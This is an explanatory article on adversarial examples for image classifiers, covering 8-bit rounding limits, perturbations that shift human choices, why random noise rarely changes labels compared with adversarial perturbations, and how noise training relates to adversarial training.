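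Collecting human ratings is slower but avoids the problem. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues built a public database of ratings for adversarial pictures and used it to evaluate fifteen metrics that might replace pixel norms.

### The floor set by 8-bit files

Ordinary image files use 8 bits per value, so they hold only whole grey levels. If a program rounds to the nearest level when it saves the picture, any change of less than half a grey level disappears. In the panda experiment, each key press strengthened the perturbation by about a quarter of a grey level, and the software rounded the result before showing it, so the first two presses should have changed nothing.

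Some of the smallest perturbations that fool classifiers are below this floor on average, such as those estimated at 0.13 of a grey level for CaffeNet and 0.16 for ResNet-50. If such a perturbation changed every value by the same amount, saving the file would restore the original exactly.

A perturbation that averages less than half a grey level can still be saved, because the changes can be uneven. The L2 size in the ResNet-50 example is 0.25, or about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation that moves about 4,000 values by one whole grey level and leaves the other 146,000 unchanged has the same L2 size and survives rounding. It may not fool the network as well as the original, because rounding also changes the perturbation's direction.

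Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say that the well-known perturbation that makes a classifier label a panda a "gibbon" is smaller than one grey level, so an 8-bit file cannot hold it. Goodfellow and colleagues put its size at about one grey level. Both claims can be nearly right. An 8-bit file cannot store a change slightly below one level exactly, but rounding to the nearest level makes the change slightly stronger instead of removing it.

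The floor is also too low to protect most ordinary models. A perturbation of one grey level can be stored in a standard image file, is below the noise threshold except in dark, smooth areas, and has reduced CLIP's accuracy to almost zero. Rounding offers no protection when an attacker can pass unrounded numbers to the model.

### Perturbations made for machines can shift human choices

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed for neural networks also affect people. They computed the perturbations using ten networks together, with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. 38 people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

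The comparison pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps its size and general look but removes most of its effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this result again in more detail, with an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

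A perturbation could cause extra errors just by covering up important details. So Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures that matched neither of the two labels they could choose, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the target label more often than chance, which is hard to explain by lost detail alone.

These perturbations changed each pixel by at most 32 grey levels in the main comparison. Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made them large enough to notice, so the experiment is not evidence about invisible perturbations. In a version with pictures of cats and dogs and unlimited viewing time, people misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the comparison pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have come from the perturbations covering details in the pictures.

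The newer experiments used maximum changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and no time limit. In the most informative one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, perturbed towards two different wrong classes. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class. In some blocks of trials, people chose the picture that looked more like the first class, and in others the one that looked more like the second. Always picking the more distorted picture would not produce the right pattern of answers, because the best answer depended on the question.

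Averaged over the four sizes, participants made the choice the networks predicted 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. At 2 grey levels they made it in 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable effect, while a neural network not used to compute the perturbations made it in 85.3%. When people only had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels.

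In a further experiment at 16 grey levels, participants preferred perturbations computed for vision transformers to those computed for convolutional networks, by 10 to 13 percentage points. The transformer perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges. Part of the effect may therefore come from faint but meaningful shapes. Veerabadran and colleagues also designed the perturbations to keep working when someone rotates, resizes or shifts the picture. An ordinary perturbation fitted to one network might affect people less.

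The 52% result shows that some information in a 2-grey-level perturbation reaches the visual system, but not that people can see the perturbation. Participants did not have to tell an altered picture from an untouched one, and a person could lean slightly towards one answer without being able to point to any difference.

Earlier studies of whether people agree with machines' labels mostly used much more obvious images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict a machine's labels for pictures such as television static, collages of features and altered digits. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and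 the answer options, agreement fell to near chance. The experiment with two versions of one photograph is less open to this objection, because both versions share the photograph's obvious features.

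## Why does random noise of the same size leave the answer unchanged?

Random noise rarely changes the answer because almost all of it moves the picture parallel to the decision boundary, and only movement towards the boundary can change the answer. An adversarial perturbation of the same L2 size moves the picture straight towards the boundary. For a simple classifier, basic geometry gives the exact difference between the two effects, and the image networks researchers have tested match that result fairly closely.

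### A classifier that adds up brightness

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example. Each picture is a square grid with a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also a tiny amount brighter in the vertical-line pictures and darker by the same amount in the horizontal-line pictures. A classifier can therefore ignore the lines and classify every picture correctly by adding up its pixel values.

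Suppose the pictures are 100 by 100 pixels and the tiny amount is one grey level. Darkening every pixel by one grey level lowers the total by 10,000 grey levels, which is just enough to bring a vertical-line picture to the decision boundary. If each pixel instead moves up or down by one grey level at random, the ups and downs nearly cancel, and the total typically changes by only about 100, the square root of 10,000. The two perturbations have the same L2 size, maximum change and RMS change, but the random one shifts the total by only about a hundredth as much.

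### Only movement towards the boundary counts

This classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks a class based on whether the total is above or below zero. Its decision boundary is flat, like a straight line in two dimensions or a plane in three.

Let w be the list of weights, and let u be w divided by its length. Then u is an arrow of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary. If a perturbation v has a component of length c along u, the classifier's total changes by c times the length of w. The rest of v lies in the d − 1 directions perpendicular to u, so it moves the picture parallel to the boundary and doesn't change the total.

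Let r be the distance to the nearest error and u the direction toward it. The shortest path to the boundary is a step of length r along u, so the smallest adversarial perturbation lies entirely in that direction.

A random perturbation has components in d perpendicular directions, and none tends to be larger than the others. By Pythagoras, the squares of these components add up to the perturbation's squared length, so each square is on average 1/d of the total. The component along u is therefore typically about 1/√d of the perturbation's length. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is about 1/388, and half the time this component points away from the boundary.

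A perturbation in a random direction therefore needs a length of about r√d to reach the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved this scaling for linear classifiers. The exact length varies a fair amount with the direction. Under a normal approximation, 57% of random lines through the picture meet the boundary at between half and twice r√d. A line almost parallel to the boundary meets it much further away.

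### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting pixels. Ordinary image files discard differences smaller than one grey level, so a classifier's answer should not change when each pixel value changes by less than that. But a linear classifier adds up all the weighted changes. If each of n pixel values changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the average size of a weight is m, the total shifts by ε × m × n.

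For example, suppose that each of 150,528 weights is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by one grey level, or 0.0039, in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by 0.59. Changing every value by the same amount in random directions typically shifts the total by 0.0015, 388 times less. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of values and the random shift only with its square root, so the gap is wider for larger pictures.

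Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. For a linear classifier, their fast gradient sign method gives the most damaging perturbation possible for a given limit on the change to each pixel. With a limit of 64 grey levels, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They then argued that deep networks fail for the same reason. Designers mostly build networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. A common part called a ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around the picture, so it should do badly on a network that is far from linear. But it worked well on real networks. At the same 64 grey levels, a multi-layer maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

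Goodfellow and colleagues also tested random noise as a defence by training maxout networks on digits with noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The trained network still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples when the noise moved each value by the full amount up or down, and 90.4% when it moved each value by a random amount within the limit. Training on adversarial examples instead cut the error rate to 17.9%. Noise was less effective because it seldom trained the network on changes in the adversarial direction.

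Their explanation is that noise has, on average, a zero component in any fixed direction. That is true but not enough, because the component could average zero and still swing between large positive and large negative values. Independent noise is mostly harmless because this component is also typically small, about 1/√d of the noise's length, where d is the number of dimensions.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard disagree with the linearity explanation and argue instead that the classifiers are too inflexible for their task. In the smallest version of their toy example, which has four pixels, a classifier that can also multiply pixel values detects the direction of the line. Fooling it takes a clearly visible change to the line.

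The two explanations mostly account for different facts. The geometry explains the ratio between random and adversarial sizes, which is about √d for any linear classifier, good or bad. It doesn't explain why the nearest error is so close. In the toy example, the nearest error is close because the classifier relies on a faint difference in brightness and ignores the lines.

### The error rate under Gaussian noise

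For Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the same reasoning gives an exact error rate. The component of the noise along u is a weighted sum of the independent draws for each pixel value, with the entries of u as the weights. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, with variance s² times the sum of the squared weights. The squares of the entries of u add up to 1, so the component along u has standard deviation s, however many pixels the picture has.

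The noise changes the answer when this component exceeds r in the direction of the boundary. The probability of that is

error rate = Φ(−r/s)

where Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, gives the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below a given value.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extend this law to any number of classes. With many classes, a noisy picture can be on the wrong side of several boundaries at once. Adding the probabilities for each boundary would count such a picture more than once, so they use a version of Φ that handles all the boundaries jointly. They also show that the noise need not be Gaussian. In a large picture, the noise along u is the sum of many small independent contributions, which is nearly Gaussian. Moving each value up or down at random by a fixed amount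 therefore has nearly the same effect as Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is that amount. This can fail if a few weights dominate the sum.

The L2 size of the noise is s√d. If the noise is the same size as the smallest adversarial perturbation, then s√d = r, so r/s is √d, or 388. To change the answer, the noise's component along u would have to be 388 standard deviations from its average. For a large number z, Φ(−z) is very close to e^(−z²/2) divided by z√(2π). With z² = 150,528, the exponential is e^(−75,264), or about 10^(−32,687). Dividing by 973 gives a Φ(−388) of about 2 × 10^(−32,690).

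Even this probability comes entirely from rare draws that are much longer than usual. If the noise always had length r, it could touch the boundary only by pointing exactly along u.

The table applies the law to stronger noise.

| L2 size of the noise, as a multiple of r | r/s | Share of noisy copies with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | about 10^(−32,690) |
| 10 | 38.8 | about 10^(−329) |
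| 50 | 7.8 | about 4 in a thousand trillion |
| 100 | 3.9 | about 1 in 19,000 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 2.6% |
| 388 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 35% |

The error rate is negligible until the noise is about 50 times the size of the adversarial perturbation, and then it rises steeply. With only two classes and a flat boundary, the error rate can't exceed 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the boundary.

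The law applies to one picture at a time, so applying it to a typical distance can mislead. By the earlier estimate, CaffeNet's typical distance to the nearest error is about 0.20. At that distance, noise of 5 grey levels per value should essentially never change the label, yet random patterns of that size changed 10% of CaffeNet's labels. This is probably because distances vary a lot between pictures, and the 10% were already very close to a boundary.

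*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point in theory, using a classifier for which the typical distance from an input to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random noise of a fixed L2 size then causes errors at a steady rate, however many dimensions there are. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, is safe from random noise because most pictures are some distance from the boundary, even if that distance is tiny compared with the noise.

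### A search within a random subspace

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues studied a case between purely random noise and a search over all directions. They picked m directions at random, whose combinations form a subspace of dimension m, and searched that subspace for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They call this perturbation semi-random noise because only the subspace is chosen at random.

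For a linear classifier, the best direction within the subspace is the projection of u onto it. Each of d perpendicular directions accounts for 1/d of u's squared length on average, so the m directions in the subspace account for m/d of it, and the projection has a length of about √(m/d). The smallest perturbation in the subspace is therefore about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall.

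The factor is √d with one direction, as before, and 1 with all d directions. In between, it drops quickly as the attacker gains directions. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, it is about 123 with ten directions and 10 with 1% of the directions (about 1,500).

The estimate also gets more reliable as m grows, because the required length varies less from one random subspace to another. According to the theorem, when there is a single flat boundary and m is at least 250, the required length is within about 15% of √(d/m) times the minimum in at least 90% of random subspaces.

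Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with three changes to their cauliflower photograph, each of which makes VGG-F classify it as "artichoke". The random noise is clearly visible. The semi-random perturbation, from a ten-dimensional subspace, is much fainter, and the worst-case perturbation is the smallest. By the formula, the semi-random perturbation should be about a third as long as the random noise and over a hundred times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

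The subspace doesn't have to look like noise. Another example used a subspace built from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. It had about 1 dimension for every 228 in the picture. A combination of these words made a network label the picture "pineapple", though the altered picture looked the same as the original. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the words are not random directions. The example also doesn't show whether physical processes produce subspaces that work as well.

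### Tests on real networks

Deep networks are not linear, so researchers had to test whether the formulas hold for them. Besides VGG-F and VGG-19, Fawzi and colleagues tested two versions of LeNet, an early convolutional network. One was trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. They again used 1,000 pictures for each network. They divided each measured length by the length the formula predicts, so a ratio of 1 means the formula is exact.

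Across the four networks, the average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with 1% to 25% of the dimensions. Ratios for individual pictures varied more, especially on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight directions. The standard deviation there was 0.34, compared with 0.06 for VGG-F and 0.08 for VGG-19.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the rule differently, by fixing the size of the perturbation, running projected gradient descent inside random subspaces and recording how often the model was wrong. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they multiplied each L2 limit by √(m/d), the curves for subspaces of different dimensions nearly coincided, as the formula predicts.

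When the limit was on the maximum change to any pixel value, multiplying it by m/d, rather than by the square root of m/d, made the curves coincide. This is because the attack adds up many tiny changes. An attacker who can alter only a random 1% of the pixel values has 1% as many changes to add up, so each must be 100 times larger. The L2 size grows only tenfold, because the other 99% of the values don't change. In a real picture, pixel values that change 100 times as much soon reach pure black or white.

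Neither of these experiments measured fully random noise. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi measured it in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), using VGG-19 and 200 ImageNet pictures. They increased the noise until 1.5% of random draws changed the label. By the law Φ(−r/s), this should happen when the noise is about 180 times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Their own formula, whose constant they had fitted to a linear digit classifier, gives about 200 times and closely matched the measurements on VGG-19. This result supports a ratio in the hundreds much better than extrapolating from subspaces does.

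Rounding errors behave much like random noise. In a test on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, coarse rounding, for example to 3 bits, distorted the pictures heavily but did not change VGG-19's label for most of them.

Sutton and colleagues found the same general pattern but different exact numbers. For each photograph they could successfully attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with L2 sizes up to ten times that of their smallest successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 2.5% of the photographs on ResNet-50 and 1.4% on VGG-19. For networks trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, the figure was typically about 41%.

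If the boundary were flat, both figures should be far lower, essentially zero for ImageNet and at most about 1 picture in 5,000 for CIFAR-10. One likely explanation is that Sutton and colleagues searched for each attack along a single gradient direction, so the nearest error may be closer than they measured. Noise at "ten times" the adversarial size would then be more than ten times the true distance. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

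### Where the argument can fail

The argument depends most heavily on the boundary being nearly flat. Random noise moves the picture a long way sideways before bringing it near the boundary, so even a gentle bend can matter. Suppose the boundary were a sphere enclosing the picture, with a radius 100 times the distance r. By Pythagoras, a sideways move of about 14r would cross it. Random noise slightly more than 14 times the adversarial size would then change the answer almost every time, whereas a flat boundary would take noise hundreds of times the adversarial size. If the boundary bends away from the picture instead, random noise is even less likely to cross it than if the boundary were flat.

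The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues therefore has a condition on the boundary's curvature. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side, at its most sharply curved point, without crossing it. This radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number of dimensions in the subspace. That is 500 times the distance for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction in a 224 by 224 colour picture.

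They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers instead of measuring the curvature, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where boundaries between different classes met. For one classifier, the curvature in the slices was low enough to meet the condition for subspaces with 0.1% of the dimensions. This is weak evidence for a single random direction, where the condition is far stricter.

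The formula can still hold when the proof doesn't apply. The proof's condition uses the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary, but random noise spreads over all directions, so its effect depends mainly on the average bend. The measurements on VGG-19 suggest that its average bend is small enough for the formula to hold. But on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that treating a network as linear around each picture works less well as the noise grows. They used this method to predict how often a ResNet-18 would keep its answer, and checked the predictions against 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The predictions were accurate for weak noise and became less accurate for stronger noise. They stayed accurate up to higher noise levels for networks trained to change their outputs more gradually.

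The argument can also fail when noise is correlated across pixels. Independent noise of equal strength at every pixel has the same standard deviation s in every direction, but correlated noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Franceschi and colleagues show that the effect of correlated noise depends on its standard deviation along u, so the law still holds with that value in place of s.

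Independent noise of one grey level changes the brightness-adding classifier's answer with a probability of about 10^(−2,174). If all 10,000 pixels instead brighten or darken together, by a single random amount with the same standard deviation, all of the change lies along u and the probability is 16%. The same flicker would have no effect on a classifier whose weights add up to zero. Correlated noise is therefore more dangerous than independent noise only if it lines up with the boundary's perpendicular.

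Franceschi and colleagues also tested VGG-19 on 30,000 ImageNet pictures, adding noise only to nearly white pixels. Their formula predicts that changing the label in 15% of draws takes noise between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the nearest error. The measured ratios mostly fell in this range, but they were sometimes higher for pictures with many white pixels, so the network tolerated more noise than predicted. Franceschi and colleagues suggest this happened because white pixels are often background, so the noise would not point in a typical direction relative to the boundary.

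When the limit is on the maximum change, the ratio also depends on how many pixel values the classifier uses. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 310 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio drops to about 1, because an attacker can affect the output only by changing that one value, and random noise changes it too.

The networks in these subspace tests and in the ImageNet noise tests are all convolutional. Han and colleagues also trained transformers, but only on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and a similar 100-class dataset, so it is less certain how closely a large vision transformer follows the √d rule. CLIP's collapse under changes of one grey level is consistent with a large gap between the distance to the nearest error and the tolerance to random noise, but testing the rule would require measuring both on the same pictures.

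## Do errors under random noise and adversarial examples have the same cause?

Errors under random noise and adversarial examples largely have the same cause. In most of the image networks that researchers have checked, the distance from a picture to the decision boundary roughly predicts both how much random noise causes errors and how close the nearest adversarial example is. But the link only appears when the noise is far larger than the adversarial perturbation, and it is not guaranteed, since a picture can keep its label in thousands of noisy copies and still have an error very close by.

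### Working backwards from the noise

If a classifier has a flat boundary, its error rate under Gaussian noise follows from the distance to the nearest error, r. Ford and colleagues use the same law in reverse and calculate the distance from the error rate. If the model gets a share p of noisy copies wrong at standard deviation s, then

r = −s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of draws fall. For p = 1%, it is −2.33, so an error rate of 1% at s = 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23.

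Only the length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions. At s = 0.1, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the noisy copy is 167 times as far away as the nearest error.

On CIFAR-10, even a 1% error rate in clearly visible noise implies that a perturbation of about one grey level per value can make the model wrong. Ford and colleagues conclude that the models' adversarial examples are not surprisingly close, given how often the models fail in noise.

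### How well real networks fit

To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test picture had a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary, noise and adversarial training, and for ImageNet networks with ordinary and noise training. Most of the results lie close to the formula's line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicts from its error rate under noise. The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 pictures, so they hide some of the variation between pictures.

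One of their ImageNet examples is a photograph of a panda. At s = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", which gives an estimated distance of 0.246 from the photograph to the boundary with that class. A PGD search for the same label found an error at 0.189, about a quarter closer. The noisy copies were about 31 from the photograph.

The panda also shows how the formula can mislead. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, labelled "indri". If that boundary were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues give only the share labelled "poodle", so we can't tell whether the noise often produced "indri" too or the boundary bends away sharply.

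A CIFAR-10 image gives more direct evidence that the two kinds of error are related. At s = 0.05, noisy copies of the image were roughly 2.8 from the original, and the network got about 1.7% of them wrong. Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of these failures. Averaging cancels most of what differs between noise patterns and keeps what they have in common. The average was only 0.33 from the original, and the network still got it wrong. The noise patterns that caused errors therefore shared a component that was itself a small adversarial perturbation. PGD found a closer error, at 0.12, and the formula predicts one at 0.11.

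In another example, however, the noise and the PGD search led to different wrong labels, so the errors involved more than one boundary.

### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. In the ordinary isoperimetric inequality, a circle has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area, so a thin border adds less area to a circle than to any other shape of the same size. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that noise lands in a region. The region to which a thin border adds the least probability is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

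This result applies to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If a noisy copy of an input falls in this set with probability p, and p is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(p) of an error. With p = 1% and s = 0.1, at least half lie within about 0.23 of an error, whatever the model's design or training.

However, the theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from the *noisy* copies, not from the clean picture. Suppose a model were wrong on exactly the inputs more than 5.71 away from a particular CIFAR-10 picture. About 1% of noisy copies at s = 0.1 are that far away, so the error rate would be about 1%. A typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture would have no error within 5.71. No real network is known to behave like this, but the claim that errors lie close to clean pictures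 depends on the measurements, not the theorem.

The theorem does constrain real networks on noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and found that, for all five networks, the distance from noisy pictures to errors was already close to the maximum the theorem allows. Such a network can keep errors further from noisy pictures only by making fewer mistakes in noise. At s = 0.6, keeping the typical noisy copy at a distance of 5 from any error would require an error rate below one in 10^15.

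Real networks are far from that, even after training on noise. One CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested with noise at s = 0.15, classified 99.9% of its training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of new ones.

### Stable under noise and still easy to attack

Sutton and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from similar geometry. They argue that a classifier can look stable when someone tests it with large random noise, even though tiny adversarial perturbations exist for most of its inputs. Suppose an input lies a distance r from a flat boundary, and a tester draws perturbations evenly from a ball of radius R around it. The probability that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

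½ × (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For CIFAR-10, with R ten times r, this is about one in ten million.

In experiments on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the typical network was vulnerable to attack on 90% of the test pictures it had classified correctly. With noise twice as large as the attack, at least one of the 2,000 random draws per picture changed the label for 0.17% of these pictures. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the size of the attack and 41% at ten times. A picture counted towards the share even if most draws left its label unchanged. At ten times the size, 83 of the 2,000 draws changed the label of one cat, and 4 changed the label of one aeroplane. Results were similar for networks that classify traffic signs, with shares of 5.1% at five times the size and 36% at ten.

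These findings mostly don't conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, because the noise is of a different size. Sutton and colleagues use noise up to ten times as long as the distance to the nearest error. For a flat boundary on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise ten times as long as that distance changes the label about once in 65 million draws. Ford and colleagues use a 1% error rate, which for a flat boundary requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance on CIFAR-10, and far more than 24 times on ImageNet.

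Their theories also scale the noise differently as pictures get larger. Most of Sutton and colleagues' theorems keep its L2 size fixed, so the change to each pixel shrinks, whereas Ford and colleagues keep the change per pixel fixed, so the L2 size grows with the square root of d.

People still disagree about what noise tests are good for in practice. Testing a model with noise the size of an attack will almost certainly find no errors. If a tester increases the noise until the model gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, a few thousand copies are enough to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but only if the boundary is roughly flat. A low error rate in noise can't show that a model is hard to attack, because the errors may form a thin spike that points at the picture, and noise will nearly always miss the spike while an attack can still find its tip.

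Ford and colleagues suggest a more modest use for noise tests, as a quick check on proposed defences. Several published defences for ImageNet models, including JPEG compression and random resizing, seemed to work because they deprived gradient-based attacks of useful gradients, but later attacks got around them. None of these defences had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given early reason to doubt them.

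A model that resists small perturbations can still fail the check. One adversarially trained MNIST network got 78.2% of digits right in noise of s = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white before using it. Rounding removes small changes, but a large random change can make a pixel round to the wrong value. The boundary of such a network is far from flat, so its errors in noise no longer indicate how well it resists attacks.

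### Adding noise to an adversarial picture

Researchers have also added noise to adversarial images. If adversarial examples were isolated points, the slightest noise would restore the correct label.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to adversarial pictures made for two digit classifiers and OverFeat, a network for photographs. They made 125 adversarial pictures for each network and classified 100 noisy copies of each picture at every noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion before the pictures fully lost their wrong labels, especially with OverFeat. The labels of the correctly classified originals were even more stable. For most photographs, either nearly all the noisy copies kept their label or nearly all of them lost it.

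Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that distorting adversarial pictures with random noise, compression or coarser colours can restore much of the lost accuracy. Their attacks, each tuned to be as small as possible, brought accuracy down to 0%. At its best strength, each method of distortion restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. This seems to be the reverse of Tabacof and Valle's result, but the two can fit together. A clean picture tolerates noise much larger than a minimal attack, so some noise strengths overwhelm the attack without hiding the object.

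If the boundary were perfectly flat, random noise could send at most half of the adversarial pictures back to the correct side, not 85%. The boundary must therefore curve around many of these pictures, at least over the distances that the noise covers.

An attacker who expects the noise can move the picture further past the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that these larger perturbations were still hard to see. When they let the attacker plan for a noise defence and take as many steps as needed, accuracy fell to zero again.

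### What training on noise or on attacks changes

If both kinds of error depend on the same distance, then training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training each increased, on average, both the noise a network tolerated and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training increased noise tolerance more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

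*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared the same three kinds of training on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by fifteen types of distortion. The table shows accuracy for some of these distortions, averaged over five strengths. Shot noise imitates the grain caused by the random arrival of light.

| CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training (s up to 0.1) | Adversarial training |
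|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Changed contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% |
| Average of all fifteen distortions | 77% | 83% | 81% |

Adversarial training, though designed to resist adversarial perturbations, raised accuracy on images with shot noise by 15 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points. Both adversarial training and training on noise made networks much less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, Ford and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86% for the ordinary network, 55% for the adversarially trained one and 19% for the one trained on noise of up to 0.1.

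The evidence that noise training protects against attacks is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues found little benefit on handwritten digits, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement on photographs. Sutton and colleagues found essentially no benefit. They trained networks for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with random changes of up to 0.1 per value. On average, the share of test pictures open to attack rose from 90% to 94%, and the mean L2 size of the successful attacks fell from 0.91 to 0.51. With changes of up to 0.5, the share was 93%, and average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93% to 89%.

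These figures are probably too pessimistic. Sutton and colleagues count a picture as open to attack if a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 5 works, which on CIFAR-10 is 23 grey levels per value. A network could improve much against small perturbations and still fail that test. Sutton and colleagues also search along a single gradient direction. Noise training tends to make a network's output smoother, so that direction may lead more directly to the boundary, making the attacks look smaller even if the nearest error is just as far away. Ford and colleagues recompute the gradient at every step, so the moderate improvement they found is more reliable.

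Where the noise is added also matters. Dziedzic and Krishnan got the most protection by adding noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and use. Noise the network was not trained with gave almost no protection against attackers who planned for it. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) structured the internal noise to match the way altered images change a network's activity. Noise modelled on one kind of attack could also help against others, but the benefit of noise modelled on one kind of natural image change mostly didn't carry over to other kinds.

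#### Why fog gets worse

Yin and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to spatial frequency, which for a stored picture is the number of light-dark cycles across its width or height. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, whereas natural pictures are strongest at low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour. The noise therefore hides fine detail first, and a network trained on noise learns to rely on the broad areas, which fog and contrast changes alter.

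They tested the idea by adding single-frequency wave patterns to CIFAR-10 pictures. Each pattern had an L2 size of 4, or about 18 grey levels per pixel value. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have improved its accuracy in fog if frequency were all that mattered. In the heaviest fog, this network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. They suggest that low frequencies hold too much of a picture's useful information for a network to learn to ignore them.

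Fine detail may also help explain why the boundary is so close. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on photographs containing only high frequencies. These images were nearly invisible to people, yet the networks classified about half of them correctly. If a classifier uses such faint patterns, small changes to those patterns are likely to make it wrong.

Blurring away the detail isn't necessarily a defence, because an attacker can use lower frequencies instead. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a compression method that removes part of the frequency content. Accuracy was up to 50% against attacks with an L2 size of 0.4 that didn't account for the compression, but 0% against attacks that did.

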